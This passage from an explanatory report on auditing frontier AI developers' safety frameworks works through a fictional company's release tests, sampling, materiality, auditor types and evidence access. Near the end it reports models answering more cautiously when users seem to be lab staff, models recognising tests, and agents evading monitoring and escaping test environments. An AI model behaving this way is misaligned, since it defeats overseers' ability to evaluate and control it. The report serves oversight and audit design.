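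The other remedy is for reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to check. This would remove much of the reward for vagueness, because "as appropriate" would earn Larkfield a public "could not determine" instead of a pass.

Neither remedy stops a company from promising less. GovAI partly defends lower promises, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. On this view, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment gave outsiders a more accurate picture of what the company would do. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

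Publicity may deter some weakening of frameworks. The European Commission's text requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks, but they send it to the AI Office and need not publish it. An auditor could list the year's deleted or weakened promises next to the compliance result. Still, a company willing to take the criticism could keep lowering its promises. Only an external minimum standard would stop it, such as the Code's requirement that a framework be at least "state of the art".

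### Combining the two

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough, with applicable regulations and industry best practice as the outside standards. They point to financial auditing, where auditors check particular figures and assess the company's wider controls.

They mainly argue that an auditor with a narrow remit may let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". By their count, leading developers' policies only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, so an auditor who looked only at those policies would miss some of the risk. They also want auditors to choose their own measures of success and to check that each test measures what it is meant to measure. Such an auditor would probably catch the fault in Larkfield's quiz.

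The alternative is to keep a compliance audit and add a separate adequacy review. The European Commission's text already divides a signatory's yearly self-assessment this way. The company records its departures from the framework and, under "framework adequacy", considers whether its measures suit its models now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must do the assessment early if it has reason to think that its adherence or the framework's adequacy has weakened, for instance after a serious incident.

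Anthropic has moved some way towards having outsiders, not just the company, assess both whether it follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic says the outside experts who review certain Risk Reports will examine its reasoning, analysis and decisions, which goes well beyond the yearly check of procedure. According to its changelog, in April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. But the experts assess a report on the risks of particular models, not the framework as a whole. When Anthropic announced the requirement in February 2026, none of its models required such a review, though it was already running pilots.

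Outsiders could learn more from separate reviews of compliance and adequacy than from a single grade. They could find out, for example, that Larkfield kept all its commitments and that experts disagree about whether those commitments are enough. Each reviewer could also stick to work they are qualified to do.

With two separate reviews, there is a risk that nobody examines the quiz. The compliance auditor confirms only that staff ran it twelve times. An adequacy reviewer who reads only the framework sees that it requires a biological-risk test before every release, which sounds sensible. The researchers who scored the twelve frameworks also worked only from the published documents, so they could not have found a fault like Larkfield's. Homewood and colleagues avoid this gap by defining an adequacy review to include how a company implements its framework. A developer that commissions two reviews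 would need to include implementation in one of the contracts and give that reviewer the questions, the scores and the reasons for the threshold.

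## How does an auditor test a written commitment?

A compliance auditor has to judge whether a company did what its published framework says. The framework's text may have changed during the year, and companies do not always announce what they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Where a company had published an account of its changes, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes that altered a commitment, or 30% if a general mention of the topic counts as identifying a change. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also changed the text of nine files without giving them a new version label.

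Language models did much of the classifying of changes in Zhu's study, using rules Zhu wrote, and no second person classified the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Auditors still need dated copies of earlier versions, because an auditor who reads only the current text will mistake any unannounced changes for part of the original commitment.

### Three ways to make a commitment testable

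Homewood and colleagues describe three methods. The one that takes the fewest resources is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, either as a pass or fail or on a scale that includes "partially compliant". Outsiders can follow the result because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the framework. But the company learns little about what to fix, and two auditors may interpret the same sentence differently. If a company promises to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report, one auditor might accept a single email to a friendly professor and another might not.

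Another method is to translate the framework into a list of controls. For each commitment, the company or a firm it hires writes down what has to be true for the company to keep it (the objectives) and the steps that make it true (the controls). Staff must be carrying out these steps before the audit begins. The auditor tests a random set of controls for each objective and reports any deviations and uncertainties. Finance and technology companies already work this way, so auditors can borrow established standards, and the company can see from a failed control what to repair. The drawback is the work of writing the list and possibly revising it before the next audit. The auditor also has to check that the list covers the whole commitment, because a company could leave out the hardest part.

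The remaining method is to rate the maturity of each process, usually on a five-level scale. The company complies if the process reaches a target level, often the third. Homewood and colleagues apply the scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

- Level 1: the company does little or no forecasting.
- Level 2: it has a documented process and repeats it, for example every quarter.
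- Level 3: staff follow the process consistently, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions.
- Level 4: the company measures how accurate its forecasts are and updates them as new information arrives.
- Level 5: its forecasts consistently match those of the best forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores.

Maturity ratings suit commitments that a company can keep well or badly. A company that makes one careless forecast and a company that forecasts carefully every quarter would both pass a yes-or-no check. But a maturity framework takes substantial resources to create, and auditors rarely use one to assess compliance. A rating also describes how a process works in general, so the fictional Larkfield might deserve level 3 for its testing even though it tested an outdated version of one model.

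Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the text as written for a minimal audit, using a short control list for a more ambitious one, and using a full control list for a comprehensive one. They don't include maturity ratings in any of the three. Leaving them out seems right for release decisions, where a reader needs to know what happened each time, though ratings could still be useful for forecasting or staff training.

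### One commitment from sentence to evidence

Larkfield's framework contains the sentence "Staff will test the final version of each model for biological risk before release." The auditor is reviewing the year in which Larkfield tested an outdated version of one of its twelve releases. In this example, Larkfield was already using the harder quiz, on which a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' scores by at least 20 points.

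The auditor and Larkfield first need to agree on what "final version" means, because engineers may keep adjusting a model until the day of release. Otherwise, Larkfield can later choose the definition that favours it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. An auditor there would want dated, written records of those decisions, since one made before a release is much more credible than one made after the auditor asked.

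Larkfield then lists four controls that rely on a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a model's file. The code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Control | Evidence | Deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The release team records the final version's fingerprint | Log of the release system | No fingerprint, or one from after the release |
| Testers run the biological test on that version | Test log with fingerprint, date and score | The fingerprints differ, or the test came after the release |
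| The officer reads the result and signs before the release | Dated signature, interview with the officer | A missing or late signature, or an officer who never saw the result |
| Testers tell the officer in writing about any exception | Register of exceptions, private interviews with testers | An exception that testers knew about and did not report |

The fingerprints in the two logs match for eleven releases. They differ for the late model, which the team finished two weeks after the test. The officer's signature is genuine and on time, but she says in an interview that she thought the score belonged to the final version. Two testers say privately that they knew it did not. The auditor has found two deviations: a test of the wrong version and an exception that nobody reported.

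The auditor needs several kinds of evidence because each has a weakness. Staff can edit a log or fail to fill it in. They can sign a document without reading it, and they may not be candid in interviews. The auditor can also ask outside experts to repeat the test on a stored copy of the final model, which would show how dangerous the model was but not what the staff knew when they released it. The access Larkfield grants determines how much of this evidence the auditor can examine.

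### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor checks four of the twelve releases at random. The chance of picking the late model is 4/12, or one in three, so two audits out of three would miss it. Checking six releases raises the chance to one half, and checking eleven raises it to 92%. If Larkfield had tested the wrong version twice, a sample of four would include at least one of the two about 58% of the time:

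1 − (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9) ≈ 0.58

Homewood and colleagues suggest sampling the controls too, which further lowers the chance of finding the mistake. Suppose the auditor tests two of Larkfield's four controls, and only the comparison of fingerprints would reveal the mistake. The auditor has a one in two chance of picking that control and a one in three chance of picking the late model, so the chance of finding the mistake is one in six.

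Samples work much better for frequent events. Suppose Larkfield's filters flag 10,000 suspicious requests a year, and its framework requires a person to review each one within 24 hours. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. If staff were late for 5% of requests, each request in the sample would have a 95% chance of being on time, and the chance that all 59 were on time would be

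0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A deviation rate of 5% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Auditors express this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To support the same claim after finding one late review, the auditor would need a sample of 93. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 reviews with none late. The number of clean cases needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

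A late-review rate below 5% may not be good enough. Five per cent of 10,000 reviews is 500 late ones, and whether that is tolerable depends on what one dangerous user could do before the review happens.

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws at random from a complete list. If Larkfield compiles its list of releases from the officer's signatures, a release that nobody signed for will be missing, and the auditor can never pick it. A safer list would come from the system that makes models available to users.

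For rare decisions with high stakes, such as Larkfield's releases, the auditor should check every case. Twelve comparisons take little time, and an auditor who sampled only four would learn little about the other eight. A deviation rate is also the wrong measure here, because even if Larkfield tests most of its models properly, a single dangerous one could cause the harm that the framework exists to prevent.

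With software, auditors can check every instance of a frequent event too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and a short program could compare the times of all 10,000 reviews. The auditor could then sample the reviews to check what the program can't, such as whether the reviewer understood the request.

### When a deviation is material

Some deviations hardly matter. Financial auditors call an error material if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts. By analogy, a deviation from a safety framework is material if it is serious enough to change a reader's judgement of the company. Anthropic applies a similar test to redactions in its Risk Reports, based on what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important.

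Anthropic's rule for promptly telling its board about a breach is narrower. It applies when a substantiated staff report involves a "material safety risk", a term the policy does not define. A backdated signature on a harmless model might create no safety risk, but a reader would want to know about it because it casts doubt on every other signature.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own deviations from the first year of its policy:

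- It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for.

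Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. An outside auditor would probably agree about the three-day delay. The missing techniques are harder to dismiss, because a low score is weaker evidence if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic may have been right that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but it was judging its own lapse. It also responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, so a later auditor would not count the same delay as a deviation.

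Suppose the repeated test at Larkfield shows that the late model raises novices' scores by 22 points. Larkfield has then released a model above its threshold without the required safeguards, which is clearly material. If the gain is only 8 points, the model stayed below the threshold through luck. The deviation still seems material, because the officer approved the release on a false belief and the people who knew it was false did not correct her. Few readers would care if she had read the right result a week early and signed a day late. They might care if she signed late for all twelve releases, since that would suggest her approval was a formality.

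Auditors should decide in advance, as far as they can, which failures count as material. Larkfield's auditor might write down before the work begins that any release without a valid test is material, and that one signature up to a day late is not. Otherwise the auditor will have to argue about materiality with a client who already knows what the audit found.

### Wording that no company can break

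Larkfield's sentence is testable because it contains "will". A company that says it "may" do something complies whether or not it does it. Zhu ranks commitment language by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are the strongest, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally recommendations.

Anthropic's current policy contains both strong and weak wording. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which an auditor can check from the publication dates. Anthropic also says it "may" use employees' feedback to improve a report, and no auditor could find a breach of that. It says it will "usually" seek feedback from trusted outsiders, but at two to four reports a year, it is hard to say how many times Anthropic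 could skip this step before "usually" became false.

Google DeepMind's wording on updating safety cases became weaker between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 stated that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. In version 3.0, according to Zhu, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An auditor could have failed the company under the old text for leaving a safety case unchanged after red-teaming, but would have had little basis to do so under the new one. DeepMind has since published version 3.1.

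Homewood and colleagues also quote DeepMind's 2025 statement that it expects its security measures to "evolve substantially". Because this is a forecast, DeepMind could be wrong but could not be in breach. They suggest that DeepMind specify which sources of new information it will rely on, how it will decide which measures to adopt, and who is responsible for adopting them.

The most demanding commitments often have the weakest wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their commitments to pause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found the same problem in earlier voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House, none of which specified what would count as satisfactory conduct.

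An if-then commitment can make such a clause testable if an auditor can observe both the condition and the promised action. DeepMind's sentence about safety cases might read, "If red-teamers defeat a safeguard that the safety case relies on, the head of safety will revise the case within 14 days." The auditor would collect the red-team reports, list the successful attacks, and look for a revision within 14 days of each. The auditor could then find that the company had broken its commitment, but the company would still decide what the revision contains.

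The if-then form doesn't help an auditor when one half is vague. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. An auditor can confirm that the internal advisory group made a recommendation and that the leadership decided on it. Whether the risks were low enough is a matter of judgement, and the framework gives no measure for it.

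A precisely worded commitment can still set a poor standard. Until June 2026, xAI's rule was to release a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, but anyone with the test could have checked the result. Zhu reports that xAI replaced the number with general language about acceptable risk. That language could support a stricter standard, but outsiders can no longer tell whether xAI meets it.

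Companies can write checkable goals even for uncertain research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and the company committed to write a report comparing the two. In October 2026, it announced that it had succeeded. An auditor could check the date and read the report, but would need an expert to judge whose discoveries were more substantial. Anthropic does not treat these roadmap goals as hard commitments.

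### What the auditor can conclude

Financial auditors have four standard conclusions, and compliance auditors could use the same four. A clean conclusion means the auditor had enough evidence and found no material deviation. The report may still list minor deviations, such as a signature that came a day late.

A qualified conclusion means that the company followed its framework apart from a specific material problem. This would fit Larkfield. The auditor might write that Larkfield kept its commitments for the year, except that on one of twelve releases it tested an outdated version and staff did not tell the officer. An adverse conclusion means that material failures were so widespread that the company did not follow its framework overall. Larkfield would deserve one if it had tested the wrong version seven times, or if the officer had never looked at a score.

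Sometimes the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. If Larkfield had deleted its test logs, the auditor could not tell which versions the team had tested, and should say so instead of assuming that Larkfield complied. This can also happen with a single commitment. If the auditor can test only twenty-five of a framework's forty commitments, the auditor should state in a clean report that it covers only those twenty-five.

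Before publishing, the auditor should let the company correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, provided that the company cannot put undue pressure on the conclusions. Larkfield might show, for instance, that two fingerprints differ only because someone saved the same model in another file format, but it should not be able to negotiate a "qualified" conclusion into a "clean" one. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to follow a standard structure covering the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning, any recommendations and the level of assurance.

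They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For Larkfield, the report would name the framework version, the twelve releases, and the test and release system in use that year. If Larkfield replaced the release system in March, the finding would still describe the previous year accurately, but customers could no longer rely on it for the next model.

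## Who could carry out the audits?

No existing type of firm has every skill needed for a compliance audit of a frontier developer. Homewood and colleagues rated six types of firm on five criteria, and none scored high on both knowledge of AI and experience of compliance reviews. They gave a brief reason for each rating, but the ratings are their own judgements from May 2025 and do not measure how well any firm has performed.

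| Candidate | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
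| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) get the best ratings overall. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and they also audit compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act. Their main weakness is limited experience with frontier AI, because each firm's responsible AI team seldom works on the most capable models. Homewood and colleagues also doubt whether the firms would want the job, because the market may be too small and they may fear for their reputations.

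AI evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They specialise in testing frontier models and have already worked out with developers how to do so securely. But they are small, and as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. At the fictional Larkfield, which tested an outdated version of one model, an accounting firm would be good at comparing the test log with the release log, but an evaluation organisation would be better at judging whether the test had revealed everything the model could do.

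The other four candidates have narrower strengths. Consultancies such as McKinsey and Accenture know how large organisations manage risk, but they rarely offer structured compliance reviews, and Homewood and colleagues see no advantage in them over the Big Four. Security audit firms such as NCC Group are good at finding weaknesses in complex systems and keeping what they learn confidential, but they know less about AI and how a company makes decisions.

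Specialist AI audit firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI can turn an abstract policy into concrete steps, which is much of the work of writing a list of controls. Their clients are usually businesses that use AI, not frontier developers, so the firms have had less need for strong security of their own.

Law firms are skilled at internal investigations, especially interviews, but usually lack the technical knowledge these audits require. Homewood and colleagues consider attorney-client privilege an advantage of using law firms, because it can legally protect sensitive findings. But a company might also use privilege to keep an unwelcome finding private, which could be a drawback for people who want to rely on the audit.

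The five criteria do not include independence, but a lack of it can rule out a well-qualified firm. Google owns Mandiant, one of the security firms that Homewood and colleagues name, so Mandiant could hardly audit Google DeepMind as an outsider. Independence is a subtler problem for evaluation organisations. Homewood and colleagues count these organisations' existing relationships with developers as an advantage, but elsewhere advise a developer to choose a reviewer that does not also sell it model evaluations.

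### Splitting the work between firms

Homewood and colleagues also consider joint audits, because one firm can make up for another's weakness. A developer could sign a separate contract with each firm, hire a consortium, or hire a lead firm that brings in subcontractors. The Big Four already bring in outside experts when an audit needs specialist knowledge.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly wants to build "dream teams" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A team might include people from an audit firm, a company that tests security by trying to break into systems, an AI safety non-profit, and perhaps a university.

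Joint audits can leave it unclear who is responsible for a check. Suppose Larkfield hires an accounting firm to check its records and an evaluation organisation to repeat the biological test. Larkfield gives the evaluators a copy of the model, and each auditor assumes that the other has checked that it matches the released version. If Larkfield handed over the outdated version, the repeated test will confirm the wrong score, and each auditor can blame the other.

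Larkfield could prevent this by making one named firm responsible for each control. It could also hire a lead firm that signs the overall conclusion and takes responsibility for its subcontractors' work. But a lead firm that knows little about AI may be unable to judge that work. An accounting firm, for example, could confirm that the evaluators followed their plan without noticing that the plan was poor.

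Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition, all built around a Big Four firm:

- **Minimalist:** a Big Four firm works alone, which suits a developer that puts low cost ahead of technical expertise.
- **More ambitious:** the Big Four firm hires an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor.
- **Comprehensive:** the Big Four firm hires several specialists, such as evaluators and cybersecurity experts, to cover all the technical subjects.

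The best choice depends partly on what the developer will let the auditor see. If the evidence consists of organisation charts, board minutes and published documents, accountants can read it without an evaluator's help. An evaluator is worth the extra cost if the audit includes test results or the models themselves.

### Who has taken on the work

Anthropic has announced several outside evaluators since September 2026, and none of them is a Big Four firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work inside Anthropic that includes testing models and safeguards. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators, who have access comparable to an employee's, can also verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which would be at least partly compliance auditing. Homewood and colleagues rated consultancies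 low on AI expertise, but Faculty may well deserve a higher rating because it specialises in AI.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. If they spread the money evenly, their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, which could pay to train and employ many evaluators.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

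A critic who writes as SE Gyges had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Six people could probably check the tests and signatures for a year's releases, but they could not follow every safety decision in a large company as it happened.

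METR's new role may include compliance work. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says that embedded evaluators such as METR would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". But that is Anthropic's description of the job, and the results METR is due to publish are risk assessments. Neither METR nor Apollo Research appears to have said publicly whether it would audit a developer's compliance with its whole framework. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for such checks, lists three METR employees and two Apollo employees among its co-authors, but it states that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement.

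The six signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, so more appointments should follow soon. As of early December, none appeared to have named an auditor under the accord. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so METR may be its choice.

It is also unclear what kind of firm the companies are supposed to hire. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the auditor has to monitor models, an evaluation organisation is the natural choice. Stan, however, lists monitoring as a task for the internal team only. The auditor would then be left to check the company's controls, and an accounting or security firm would be better suited to that.

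Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements for assessors. Her point still seems right, because the accord would accept either a six-person team of AI researchers or an accounting firm that had never examined a frontier model.

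Established auditors are showing interest in the field. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, November 2026), by a risk consulting partner at EY, advises directors on overseeing AI more actively, although EY does not appear to have announced an audit appointment under the accord. Desai also describes a new joint service from AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI systems. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service does not cover safety frameworks, but it may give accountants some of the experience they lack.

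### A shortage of people

Nobody appears to have counted how many people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Kahn reports that few people know enough about both the technology and corporate governance, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers. Auditors therefore compete for staff mainly with the companies they would audit.

Estimates of the shortage depend on what an audit team has to know. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. If Larkfield's releases depended on eight kinds of specialist, its audit team would need at least eight people. If the accord's six signatories were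 all similar and refused to share auditors with their rivals, they would need at least 48 between them.

Chiodo's rule seems too strict for much of a compliance audit. An auditor doesn't need experience training models to see that a signature came after a release, or that two logs refer to different versions. The rule makes more sense for commitments that involve judgement, such as a promise to have strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. An accounting firm could do much of the routine checking, so that the scarce specialists could focus on those commitments.

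Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and suggest accrediting auditors to help. These aims may conflict. In *The Launch of AVERI*, written in January 2026, Brundage worried that auditors might produce huge numbers of poor audits to make money and meet "unrealistic deadlines". That was months before the White House set its December deadline. Illinois allows more time, since its audit requirement begins in 2028.

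### Keeping up with new models

Auditors can keep up with a company's records more easily than with its models. A test of a model's abilities can go out of date within months, but auditors can check signatures the same way every year, however capable the models become.

An outsider's tests can also be less reliable if models respond differently to different users. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models do this. Its researchers gave models the same tasks and varied only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. An evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account might therefore see more cautious behaviour than the public does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models'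 reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for both their more ambitious and their comprehensive versions. Auditors might then not find a mistake that Larkfield made in January until the following January, when the company may already have replaced the model. Staff may also behave better than usual around the time of an annual review.

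A review before each release would catch the mistake sooner, and any extra care that staff took would come at the right time. But it could delay releases, which companies are likely to resist, and it would need more auditors. Suppose an annual audit takes six people eight weeks, and a review of a single release takes the same six people two weeks. Reviewing Larkfield's twelve releases would then take 144 person-weeks, three times the 48 needed for the annual audit.

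Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day. For Larkfield, a program could compare the fingerprints of the tested and released versions at each release, leaving the auditors free to interview staff and examine the tests.

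### AVERI promotes audits but does not sell them

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched in January 2026 and aims to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. He had spent seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy and advised on preparing for human-like AI. AVERI relies on donations, some from a company that insures AI risks. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI did not want to conduct audits as a business. He expects accounting, assurance and testing firms to move into the work, or new companies to form.

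AVERI works on what those firms would need. It was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" detailed enough for auditors to act on. A gold standard might specify, for example, when a company should give auditors information about how it trains its models, and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

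The institute also builds tools, and its researcher Sean McGregor helped develop BenchRisk, a way of assessing the quality of the benchmarks that companies use to test their models. An auditor could apply it to a company's internal tests and publish the assessment without revealing the questions. With a tool like this, an auditor might have caught the flaw in Larkfield's original biology quiz, on which no model could ever reach the company's threshold.

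AVERI plans to take part in some pilot audits with companies. Brundage describes the goal as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", so the institute would help show that audits can work and leave routine audits to others.

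## What would auditors need to see, and how could secrets be protected?

To find out whether a company kept its commitments, an auditor needs internal records, conversations with staff and sometimes access to the models. An auditor who reads only what the company publishes can do little more than compare one public document with another. Developers have good reasons to guard much of this internal information, so an audit depends on what they agree to show and on how well the auditor can keep it secret.

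### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural information describes the processes it has set up to do so. Operational information covers what staff actually do day to day. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them. At the fictional Larkfield, each kind could expose a breach that auditors would probably miss if they had only the other three.

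| Kind | Typical sources | Larkfield's commitment | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | The board approves every change to the framework | The minutes contain no vote on the latest change |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, request tickets | A second engineer approves each test plan | One engineer has been approving her own plans |
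| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs | A person reviews each flagged request within 24 hours | Reviewers mark requests as reviewed without opening them |
| Technical | System logs, test results, tests of live systems | Filters cover every route to the model | A test request gets through unfiltered on one customer's connection |

The careless reviewers would leave perfect records, with every request marked on time. An auditor would catch them only through a walkthrough (following a piece of work from start to finish) or a candid interview.

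Homewood and colleagues propose that a minimal review use only structural information, a more ambitious one add procedural information and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one use all four kinds. Larkfield's original mistake, testing an outdated version of one model, showed most clearly in the system logs, which count as technical information. The minimal review would miss it, and the more ambitious one would probably find it only if a tester spoke up.

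The most revealing sources are often, but not always, the most confidential. Homewood and colleagues rate system logs, test results and walkthroughs as highly confidential, but inquiries made outside the company as low in confidentiality. If Larkfield says it consulted two biologists before a release, for example, the auditor can call them. Homewood and colleagues also give a low rating to internal reports, including incident reports. A developer might well dispute that, since a detailed account of a break-in could help someone repeat it.

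Internal documents can also differ from public ones on the same subject. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speedup was more than twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

### How far to look inside the model

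*The limits of black box evaluations* distinguishes black-box access, in which an evaluator sends requests to a model and examines the replies, from white-box access, in which the evaluator also looks inside the model. Full white-box access includes the weights and the calculations the model performs with them. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see this reasoning when it tested their internal models in early 2026.

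Deeper access matters most when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. A black-box tester sees only the good behaviour. A grey-box tester can also read the model's written reasoning, which might mention the test. A white-box researcher can search the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognised the test, though the methods are still imperfect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluations need to be hard to game, especially those for the risk of losing control of a model, and notes that developers have granted pre-release access voluntarily.

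A compliance auditor can do much of the job without seeing the weights. The auditor can check which version Larkfield tested by watching the company's own computer calculate the model's fingerprint. White-box access is useful when a commitment in the framework depends on the model's internals, or when the auditor doubts a test result and wants an expert to repeat it.

### Right about one part, wrong about the company

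Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion reached by judging a whole company from only a part or a simplified picture of it. An auditor can make this error even if their findings are accurate.

One cause is that the auditor may never see some of the developer's models. Larkfield might let outsiders test every model it releases while its engineers use a more powerful one internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

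Records of computing use can expose such a model, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. Suppose Larkfield owns 10,000 chips, or 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and its declared training, research and service to customers account for 55 million. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the missing 32.6 million chip-hours could supply about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the Illinois act's threshold for a frontier model.

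The gap would not prove that Larkfield had hidden anything, because chips can sit idle. Large training runs also usually fall well short of full speed, and at 40% of full speed the missing hours would supply only about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to reach the threshold. The missing hours would still be enough to run an undisclosed model on more than 3,000 chips all year, so the auditor should ask what those chips were doing. The auditor should also ask for invoices from cloud providers, because Larkfield could use rented chips that its own records leave out.

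Anthropic says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive material, such as computing and training information, but it can share this with an evaluator. METR's staff reviewed internal data on training compute during their recent work at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

An auditor can also examine the right model in the wrong configuration. A model's capabilities depend on its instructions, its filters, the tools it can use and how long it may work on an answer. If Larkfield tested a model without web access and added a browser the next week, the fingerprints in the two logs would still match, so the auditor would also need a record of the settings.

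Parts that work separately may also fail together. Larkfield's filter might flag every suspicious request in a test, and its reviewers might keep up with the 500 flagged requests they receive each day. An auditor who tested the filter in March and watched the reviewers in June could pass both. But if a popular new release produced 2,000 flags a day, most would wait too long for review.

Finally, a company can have a secure product and insecure internal systems. Larkfield's customers may be unable to copy the weights, while hundreds of engineers can copy them from a research server. AI agents working inside the company can pose a similar danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents evaded developers' monitoring, escaped their test environments and reached outside systems. An auditor would have learned little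 about those weaknesses from testing the released products.

### Why employees hold back

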